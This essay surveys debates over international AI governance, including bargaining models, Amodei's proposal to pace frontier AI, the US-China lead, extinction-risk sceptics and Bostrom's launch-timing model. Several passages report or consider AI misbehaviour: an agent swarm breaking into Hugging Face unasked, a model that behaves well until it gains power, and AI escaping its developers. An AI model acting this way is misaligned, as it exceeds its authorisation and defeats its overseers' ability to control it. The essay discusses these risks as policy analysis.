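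Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that in almost every international agreement, states must settle the terms before they can worry about cheating. There are usually many possible versions of a treaty that everyone would prefer to no treaty, and states disagree about which is best. Earlier theorists had concentrated on cheating, and concluded that states cooperate more easily when they care about the long run, because cheaters then have more future cooperation to lose. Fearon agrees, but finds that the same patience makes bargaining harder. If a deal will last for decades, so will the advantage of better terms, and it becomes worth holding out for them.

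In Fearon's model, two states face two possible deals and each prefers a different one. Each waits for the other to give in, and both lose something for as long as they wait. If neither gives in at once, the average time to agreement is

T = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

x − y is the difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what the states lose each year without a deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. Fearon gives an example in which the difference is 1, each state loses 5 a year and r is 10%. The average wait is then one year. If r is 2%, because the states are more patient or expect the deal to last longer, the wait is five years. If r stays at 10% but each state loses ten times as much without a deal, the wait is about five weeks.

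A treaty on superintelligence would have to last a very long time, so the model supports Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of endless haggling. But each year of delay would carry a risk of extinction, and governments that took that risk seriously would settle the shares quickly. Those that haggled for years would mostly be governments that weren't very frightened, and they would be unlikely to sign even a halt that left the shares unsettled.

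Bargaining over shares could prolong the race it is supposed to end. When states don't know how much delay hurts the other side, the one that minds delay less holds out longer and tends to get the better deal. A government that is terrified of extinction therefore has a reason to hide its fear, and the convincing way to do that is to keep building AI.

The model allows only two possible deals, so the states cannot split the difference. When Fearon lets the states offer any compromise, the theory predicts immediate agreement if they know each other's position, and makes no clear prediction if they don't. With more than two parties, the others can also threaten to go ahead without the one holding out. That might work on a middling power, but a treaty on AI without the United States or China would be worth little.

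The historical cases in Fearon's article are suggestive, though they are illustrations rather than a systematic test. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments did not make the important concessions until May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority ran out. In the Uruguay Round, two rounds later, the United States and the European Community were so deadlocked over farm subsidies that they let the equivalent deadline pass three times. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so negotiators would have no such deadline to press them to agree.

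The early Cold War is closer to the case of AI. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and American officials said they couldn't accept arms control without them. Fearon thinks disagreement about the terms was the bigger obstacle. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles and President Eisenhower knew the arms race was expensive, but they expected the Soviets to give in first. A government with a lead in AI could reason the same way. In the insurance example, the leading party is also the one that turns down an even split.

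## The case for a leading coalition that acts first and shares afterwards

A government that expects worldwide talks to drag on, or expects its rivals to cheat afterwards, may prefer to act first and share later. People who hold this leading-coalition view may accept a global agreement in principle, but think it would come too late or that nobody could check whether China was keeping it. They also think a Chinese lead would be a disaster in its own right. Campbell (2026) shares some of this pessimism about talks. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, written just before the two presidents met in September 2026, Campbell thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks.

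Anthropic, Amodei's company, has repeatedly argued that democracies should lead in both building and deploying AI, because the leaders can shape the rules that govern it. Democracies already have far more computing power, so the company thinks their main task is to avoid squandering that advantage. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

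### What Amodei asks for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes using some of the lead for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gives two reasons for doing this now. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

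He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous agents from the weak models of the time. Now that they have better models to study, he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei wants frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside each company, much as employees do. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Amodei also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.

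Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A company can ignore the problems found by an evaluator with no such backing. Amodei does want governments to require evaluators at the other companies. In a second essay, published in November while Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, he also proposed giving the government power to block dangerous models. That would answer much of Karpf's objection if Congress passed such a law.

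Amodei's other requests to Washington are about China. According to Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. He also wants action against unauthorized distillation, in which one company trains its model on another's outputs, and better security at AI companies. Some agreements among developers would also need government support, since competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law.

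China's part comes last. Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. He doesn't expect much soon. In a television interview a few days later, he would grant only that the United States and China could probably sign a ban on using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

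### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei says that any American slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian rivals. If the United States slows by more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead. On this account, a Chinese lead is bad whether or not alignment turns out to be easy. The Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and if they kept control, Amodei argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with drones.

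Simple arithmetic shows how tight the limit is. Suppose the United States is M months from some dangerous capability at full speed, that China is L months of progress further back, and that China advances at a fraction r of the full American speed. The United States can then delay the capability by

D = (M + L)/r − M

months before China gets there first. If China moves at full speed, r is 1 and the delay is simply L. It makes no difference whether the Americans stop completely for a while or slow down gradually. With the capability 12 months away and a lead of six months, the formula gives:

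| China's speed, as a share of full American speed | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months |
| 90% | 8 months |
| 75% | 12 months |
| 50% | 24 months |

To get his extra year or two, Amodei would therefore need China to advance at between half and three quarters of the American speed. That explains why his essay about slowing down discusses export controls so much. He expects his measures to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years if the government and companies carry them out well. Without measures of this kind, China would draw level as the United States slowed down.

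*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes the best case that the United States can slow down without falling behind China. Its research lead is only a few months, but Parrack estimates that it has about nine times as much computing power. More chips let labs run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers, though research speed rises less than proportionally. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. Even so, the United States could match China's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security.

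The leading coalition would also have far more chips for running AI systems. If China has 1 unit of chips and the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 units for research, China has 0.5 left to run AI workers or military systems and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much.

A country doing research nearly twice as fast should be extending its lead, yet the American lead is still a few months. Parrack's explanation is that computing power matters more as AI does more of the research, so the largest effect has yet to come. Chinese firms may also be catching up by copying. Parrack warns that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or distill American models, and says American labs are not on track to secure themselves against a state. A slowdown would at least give the labs time to secure themselves.

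Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard for an international deal. He would fall back on going as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down, only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. A well-guarded lead might be enough if it takes 18 months, but no lead the United States could plausibly have would cover ten years.

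### One country or several

Amodei's plan leaves competing companies in place. Other versions of the view would combine them, partly because China might pool its chips while American firms kept theirs separate. The US National Project that Barnett and Scher describe is at one extreme. It would have the fewest partners to consult and would give one government the most power.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a less centralized arrangement, made up of four institutions that could develop step by step:

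- Each country would regulate its own frontier developers, eventually approving large training runs in advance.
- An International AI Agency, modeled on the nuclear inspectorate, would harmonize and monitor the national rules, and promote access to AI and its benefits.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.
- The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together, in a partnership with private companies.

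Belfield thinks the partnership could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one state or by big technology companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if that worked, and later absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. But Belfield would start some sharing earlier, because access to chips is the main reason to join any of the four institutions.

The scheme depends on advanced AI still needing enormous numbers of chips. In 2024 Belfield estimated that the largest training run of 2030 might use tens of millions of them and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Few companies could pay for such a run or supply the chips for it. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better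 algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or if developers could spread training across many sites. He also says that building the institutions may take years or decades, which is a problem for a view that rejects a global treaty as too slow.

The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a project run by several democracies to one run by the United States alone. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he says that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence. If that country controls the only superintelligence, one person could end up with no constraints. Even five democracies are unlikely to all turn authoritarian. Their governments would also write the AI's basic instructions together, and none of them would want it to help, for example, an American president overthrow American democracy. MacAskill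 thinks this would make any single member less likely to turn authoritarian.

Suppose each of five members independently has a 20% chance of turning authoritarian. The chance that all five do is about 0.03%, and the chance that at least three do is about 6%, but the chance that at least one does is 67%. The protection a coalition offers therefore depends on whether the other members can stop one that turns authoritarian. If most of the chips are in the United States and American soldiers guard them, the other four members' votes may do little to restrain the US government. The risks are also unlikely to be independent, because AI that makes a coup easier in one country would make it easier in the others.

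MacAskill admits to "a huge tension" between such a project and his wish for power to be widely distributed. People who worry about existential risk sometimes favor concentrating power because it seems safer if fewer groups can cause a catastrophe. He doesn't consider this insane, but he expects any single ruler to have mistaken values and little reason to reflect on them. He presents a joint project by several democracies mainly as an improvement on an American one, not as the ideal.

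The members would also have to agree on votes, costs and ownership before they started. They might own the project jointly, as states once owned the satellite organization Intelsat. Including allies makes the project safer from a coup, but it also brings back some of the bargaining that a leading coalition is meant to avoid.

### What a lead is worth, and how it looks from outside

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But his *The Race to What?* (2026) complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Different countries may lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, robotics and the use of AI in factories. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers to build and use drones. A lead would matter only if it created a specific gap,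 such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from, and if that gap lasted longer than the time between two model releases.

Some people who want to race have a much larger advantage in mind. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* says they often assume, without stating it, that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to achieve complete world domination. Nobody has shown that this is possible, or ruled it out. It is more plausible if AI can improve itself, as Amodei himself fears, because a small lead might then grow quickly.

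Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that the same AI would obey the Chinese state. Amodei does allow for both possibilities, since he says Chinese projects would run the alignment risks too. He is less convincing when he contrasts them with American companies that are "carefully preventing" those risks. Shultz points out that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment, and the swarm that alarmed him was American.

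If Bauschard is right that a modest lead matters little, the United States could safely slow down by more than its lead, and Amodei's limit would be too strict. If a lead is decisive, the limit makes sense, but China then has as much reason to fear falling behind as the United States does.

Chinese commentators reacted with hostility. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who says Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that worldwide pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suspects that Anthropic wants protection from Chinese open-source competitors. Global Times is state-run and has its own reasons to attack export controls, and a company can profit from a policy that is also right. But Xiang's objection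 doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Amodei could answer that a stronger United States would get a better deal, though Dulles and Eisenhower thought the same in 1955.

Amodei's language may also make cooperation with China harder. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, argues in a reader's letter to The Straits Times that it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate (*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, 2026). Falcucci cites a study which found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study covered ordinary citizens, not the leaders who negotiate. Falcucci thinks export controls may still be sound policy, but would put more emphasis on what both countries stand to lose.

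Softer words won't help much if the policy itself frightens the states it excludes. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects if they believed that US companies were close to human-level AI. They would want to act before the American advantage became permanent, even if Washington saw its lead as a safety margin. The danger probably grows with the size of the lead, so a plan to widen it over three to five years would probably make an attack more likely. Taiwan also makes nearly all of the leading chips, so a war there could destroy much of the coalition's advantage.

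Even a coalition that kept the peace would not cover everyone who might build dangerous AI. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* accepts Amodei's account of how large the risks are, but argues that risks this large mean governance must extend beyond the coalition. It recommends a United Nations process on verification and a body with wider membership that could restrict the most dangerous systems.

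### China and second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should aim for a mutual deal and be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get one. The obvious means are restrictions on trade in chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei wants such restrictions so that America's lead will grow, whereas Goldstein and Salib would threaten them to get a deal that both countries could accept.

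The proposal suits China's interests better than a demand that it accept its present rank. It also gives China a reason to sign soon, since waiting could leave it further behind. But the proposal has several difficulties.

A threat works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by complying. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, so it has used up part of the threat. If it tightens the controls now, as Amodei recommends, it will have fewer new restrictions to threaten, but it could offer to lift more existing ones. Beijing might doubt that Washington would lift them, because that would let China catch up, which many supporters of the controls want to prevent.

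Beijing may also doubt the threat. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes US technology controls in December 2026 as caught between dealmaking with China and strict enforcement, and expects some middle path. A government that might trade the chips for other concessions, such as purchases of American goods, is not in a strong position to demand a slowdown for them, and smuggling weakens the threat further.

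China can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and within weeks both governments had suspended some of their restrictions. That episode shows that export controls can be bargained over, and that using them would also hurt the United States. If throttling worked very well, Chinese leaders might see the closing window that Bauschard describes and choose sabotage over a treaty.

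Even if a threat succeeded, the United States and China would still have to settle the terms of the mutual deal. If both countries stop where they are, the American lead becomes permanent. If both may advance to the same ceiling, China catches up. If the ceiling rises over time, someone has to decide whether it rises at the same rate for both. Each version reduces the danger, but each produces a different balance between the two countries.

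A promise to share the benefits later may not make up for a lower rank. Suppose that without a deal the United States would get 80 units of the gains from AI and China 20, and that an American offer would double both amounts. China would then get 40, but if its leaders care only about the gap between the two countries, they would be worse off, because the gap would grow from 60 to 120. When both governments think like this, any gain in rank for one is a loss for the other, and they can both gain only from a lower risk of catastrophe.

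Real governments presumably care about both wealth and rank, so generous payments might help. Cures for diseases and a share of the profits could win over many countries that have no hope of leading. But China has some hope of leading, and before it slows down it might want to know whether the coalition will ever let it catch up. Amodei's plan to widen the American lead suggests that the coalition would not, at least for the next few years.

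## Objections to the idea of a common danger

The survival-first, shares-first and leading-coalition views all assume that AI endangers everybody and that rivals should change their behavior because of it. Many people disagree. Some think extinction is too unlikely to organize world politics around. Others accept the danger but are more afraid of whoever would be in charge of preventing it, or think a long delay would lead to too many deaths.

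### Whether extinction is likely enough

Soon after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments should not make the risk a global priority. They wrote that one species usually wipes out another by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI was doing none of these. AI also needed people to mine its metals, build its chips and run its power stations, so they thought a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. In their view, it could manage without them only if machines ran the whole economy, which would take a long time and offer many "natural checkpoints" at which people could step in.

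Some critics compared the case for worrying about extinction from AI to Pascal's wager, in which the penalty for wrongly rejecting God is so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. They did not call extinction impossible, but argued that governments can pass only so many laws in a year and that worrying about a remote catastrophe would distract them from surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs.

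The comparison with Pascal works only if the chance of catastrophe is tiny, but the median AI researcher puts it at 5% or 10%. Jones's spending model doesn't depend on an infinite loss either. The checkpoints are a better argument, but they help only if someone acts on them, and a company racing a rival may see the warning and carry on. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) adds that treaties and regulators can take decades to set up, so a government that waits for obvious danger may act too late. An AI as good as the best AI researchers could also speed up robotics, which would make an economy without people possible sooner.

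In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. They also expect organizations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has succeeded at lesser ones. In their example, if a robot steals paperclips because its owner asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

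Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled out an impact. But astronomers took the 2% seriously while they were measuring. With AI, it may be possible to measure the risk decisively only once somebody builds the dangerous system, and a system that behaves well until it has power would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

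They want governments to gather better evidence and invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. That includes finding weak points in hospitals' computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that keeping advanced AI in a few hands would gain only months, because freely downloadable models are months behind the best ones. To gain more time, governments would have to control which models and research people may publish. They also concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who can do harm without first reorganizing a company. An AI that escaped its developers wouldn't have to wait for slow organizations either, so the electricity comparison is much more convincing about jobs than about loss of control.

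Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that the leading companies have no idea how to build a superintelligence and are many key innovations away from one. Recent results make such confidence hard to justify. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it got one in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Both examples come from *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). Williams sympathizes with the sceptics but finds none of their arguments decisive, and thinks the best of them show at most that the change will be slower and smaller than others expect.

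Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof, so these results are stronger evidence against Newport than against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose doubts are about hospitals and factories. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes those doubts with the example of a major social media site that released an untested update to its built-in AI, which promptly declared itself "MechaHitler". This shows that a company can be reckless, but a social media chatbot isn't the sort of safety-critical use that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

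In September 2026, Narayanan argued that Anthropic's figures on automated research did not point to an imminent intelligence explosion, because people still do the work that is hard to specify as a task. He thinks this human bottleneck keeps people in control, and that they could lose control if AI improved itself in a closed loop without them. He would regulate such a loop, which he considers a better target than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

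Nobody has proved that the risk of extinction is close to zero. Such proof would defeat the survival-first argument, because survival would already be secure. The sceptics' arguments do, however, limit what supporters of a survival-first treaty can ask of people who share those doubts. These people might accept a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement, but they would have little reason to accept a worldwide halt and the policing it would need.

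### Who would hold the power

Narayanan and Kapoor also raise an objection that would hold even if the danger were real. They argue that uniting humanity against a superintelligence means concentrating power over AI, and they worry more about what people will do to one another with AI than about a superintelligence. Their defense is to spread that power out, for instance by letting anyone download capable models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

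A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe, and reducing the risk of losing control of AI can increase the risk of such a dictatorship. Suppose ten independent projects each have a 2% chance of losing control of a superintelligence. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18%. Merging them into a single project cuts this to 2%. But if there is a 20% chance that the people running the merged project use it to seize permanent power, the total risk rises to about 22%. Assuming there was no chance of a seizure with ten projects, the merger reduces the total risk only if it creates less than about a 17% chance of one.

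Some critics think warnings of existential risk from AI serve the people who would end up with the power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects to the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its builders can keep everyone safe from it. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that AI executives may have selfish reasons for supporting a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Even if the warnings are true, it would be unwise to let AI companies write the rules.

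Countries with no frontier developer have another reason to be suspicious, because even a promised share of the benefits could leave them dependent. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect the United States and China to use such promises as they use foreign aid, to win allies. Poorer countries would have to choose a supplier and would gain little control over the technology. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that a country with bargaining power should ask for more. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, so it might demand help building its own frontier systems as well as access to American ones. That would spread power more evenly, but it would also create more places where somebody could lose control of an AI.

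The best reply is that racing also concentrates power, which a halt could prevent. If a halt covers every project, including those of the American and Chinese armed forces, the leaders give up the most because they had the best chance of winning. A halt with exceptions might concentrate power instead. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military and could make a coup easier. He thinks a properly verified international ban on all new frontier systems might avoid these problems, although the body enforcing it could become totalitarian. Bengio wants institutions that stop any single person, company or government from abusing such power, and points out that solving alignment would not create them.

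The worry about power therefore narrows the survival-first view considerably. Supporters of that view can still ask for a halt before anyone divides the money, but because enforcing a halt gives somebody power, the parties can't leave all questions of control until afterwards. If the leading states exempt themselves from the halt, the worry defeats the view outright, because the other states would be giving up their own chances in order to protect someone else's lead.

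### What delay costs people alive now

Bostrom's paper is mainly about the harm of delaying superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building one to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will die without it.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everybody. Launching now then gives people more years than never launching if

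(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Few people want to wait forever, and even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. In his basic model the best delay is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

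where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With Bostrom's death rates (1/40 and 1/1,400), it gives:

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts risk by 2% a year | By 10% a year | By 20% a year | By 50% a year |
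|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 28 years | 15 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |

Waiting usually achieves too little to be worth the deaths when research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when research is fast. Bostrom also tries versions in which people discount the future or dislike gambling with their lives, and these assumptions usually lengthen the delays somewhat.

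The paper argues against long pauses, but some of the delays it supports are long by the standards of AI politics. A government that puts the risk at 50%, and thinks research cuts it by a tenth each year, should wait more than nine years even if it cares only about people now alive. The United States is a few months ahead of China, so it could not wait that long without a deal between them.

Bostrom prefers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", hurrying to build the AI system and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go much faster once people have the finished system to study. This assumes that researchers can safely contain the system while they study it, and MIRI's doubts are largely about that assumption. Bostrom does think the United States and China might jointly suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors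 checking that their biggest data centers are idle.

The best delay also depends on who is waiting. With a 50% risk that falls by 20% a year, the formula gives a delay of nine years for someone with 60 years left to live and 18 months for someone with eight. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. Bengio, by contrast, observes that the people arguing for speed are often very rich and have money in AI.

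Whether poor people should want an early launch depends on whether they would get the treatment. Bostrom assumes that everyone gets it and leaves aside most questions of distribution. If a person instead has a 10% chance of getting it and otherwise lives the usual 40 more years, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to about 77%. With a 1% chance it is about 25%, and someone with no chance should accept no risk. So even an argument for launching early depends partly on how people divide the gains.

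Average life expectancy also doesn't show who lives and who dies. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In that case, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because it would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would agree to that. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as the world not ending.

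The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. He also worries that politicians might take such reasoning literally, though Bostrom says his models don't imply any particular policy. The models still support securing survival first where the risk is high and research is making progress, but only through a halt with an end in sight. They also suggest that some people will be hard to persuade, especially old and sick people who think the risk is low.

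### Whether the future has to be human

Supporters of a long delay often reply that future people matter too. If humanity survives, vastly more people could live in the future than are alive today, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would be worth more than getting new medicine a decade sooner. Bostrom made a version of this argument in 2003, but the 2026 paper sets future generations aside.

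Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) argues that the usual case for delaying AI depends on an unstated preference for the human species. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilization, but AIs that killed everyone might go on to build their own, with vast numbers of minds that have experiences and preferences. Impartial utilitarians aim to maximize total well-being, whoever has it, so they can't count that future as worthless just because nobody in it is human.

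He accepts that a utilitarian could still defend delay, for example by showing that AIs would not be conscious or would create a great deal of suffering, but he complains that supporters of delay seldom make such arguments. When critics say that nobody knows whether an AI civilization would have any value, he replies that it could also turn out better than a human one.

Critics answer that the uncertainty is not so evenly balanced. People know that human lives can be worth living, and children share much of their parents' outlook, while an AI that had just killed everyone would probably care about very different things. Barnett replies that human data and training will shape AIs too. How much this shaping would preserve human values is much the same question as whether alignment will work.

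Even if Barnett is right about utilitarianism, his argument matters mostly to effective altruists and others who support delaying AI for the sake of the very long-run future. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to governments and citizens who don't want to die, and Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time. People who want their grandchildren to inherit the world also have a reason to avoid extinction that doesn't depend on a theory that is neutral between species.

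For everyone else, Barnett falls back on the argument that a delay would mean deaths AI could have prevented. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. Counting only people alive now, that would save about 82 million lives on average. About 680 million people would die during those ten years, and if AI could have saved them all, the pause would lose far more lives than it saved. But if AI medicine would have reached only one in ten of them, the pause would lose 68 million lives, fewer than it saved. Even if AI could have saved everyone, a pause would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasted.

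## Whether racing pays, in theory and in experiments

Whether a state should hold back depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like this. Suppose two evenly matched states must each choose to hold (keep AI within safe limits) or race towards superintelligence.

- If both hold, each gets 50.
- If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 20, unless there is a disaster, which leaves both with 0. The probability of a disaster is p.
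- If both race, each is equally likely to end up with the 100 or the 20, so it expects 60 unless there is a disaster. The probability of a disaster is now q, which is higher than p because both are in a hurry.

The table gives what each choice is worth to a state on average.

| Chance of disaster (p, q) | Rival holds: hold | Rival holds: race | Rival races: hold | Rival races: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
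| 30%, 50% | 50 | 70 | 14 | 30 |
| 60%, 80% | 50 | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| 90%, 99% | 50 | 10 | 2 | 0.6 |

When p is 30%, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and end up with 30 each, although they could have had 50 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect gains by betraying the other, but both would do better if both kept quiet.

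Cooperation gets easier as racing gets more dangerous. When p is 60%, a state prefers to hold if its rival holds and to race if its rival races. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after the example of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Both states prefer that both hold, and neither has a reason to cheat if it trusts the other to hold. When p is 90%, holding is better whatever the rival does, so neither state needs to trust the other.

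Suppose a treaty makes the winner split the gains evenly, so that each state gets 60 if there is no disaster. (Whether the winner would obey is a separate problem.) With p at 30%, racing is worth 42 and holding 50 if the rival holds. If the rival races, racing is worth 30 and holding 42. Holding is now the better choice either way, although the technology is as dangerous as before. How the states divide the gains can therefore decide whether cooperation is stable, which is a large part of the shares-first view.

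The winner need not split the gains evenly. In this example, handing over 29 of its 100 is enough. If it hands over only 25, racing alone is worth 52.5, so each state would like to be the only racer. But once one state is racing, the other does slightly better by standing aside (31.5) than by joining in (30). Supporters of a leading coalition hope for roughly this outcome, but the two states would first have to settle which of them would lead.

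The division matters during a pause too. Suppose the pause gives one state 70 and the other 30. With p at 60%, the state with 30 would rather race alone, which is worth 40 to it. Its rival would then race as well, and both would expect 12. Asking China to accept second place permanently creates the same problem.

States that disagree about the danger expect different payoffs from racing. If one government puts p at 30% and the other at 60%, the optimistic one will race whatever the other does, and the pessimistic one will race because it expects this. Better evidence of danger helps only if it reaches the optimist. An even split of the gains would persuade the optimist to hold even if it still put p at 30%, but it would fail with a government that put p below about 17%. A government that put p at 5% would value one state building superintelligence and sharing the gains at 57 for each state,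 more than it would expect from holding.

### Which game describes AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control for superintelligence would be very unstable because the temptation to break out of it would be too great. The commentator Hunter Ash made a related argument in 2026. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, so the threat of retaliation deters an attack. People who fear superintelligence believe that building it amounts to using it, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds an aligned one. Ash concludes that holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

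*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, quotes both arguments and replies to them. Its model sets the value of nobody building superintelligence at 0. If winning is worth W and doom is a loss of size D, building alone is worthwhile only when the chance of doom is below

W / (W + D).

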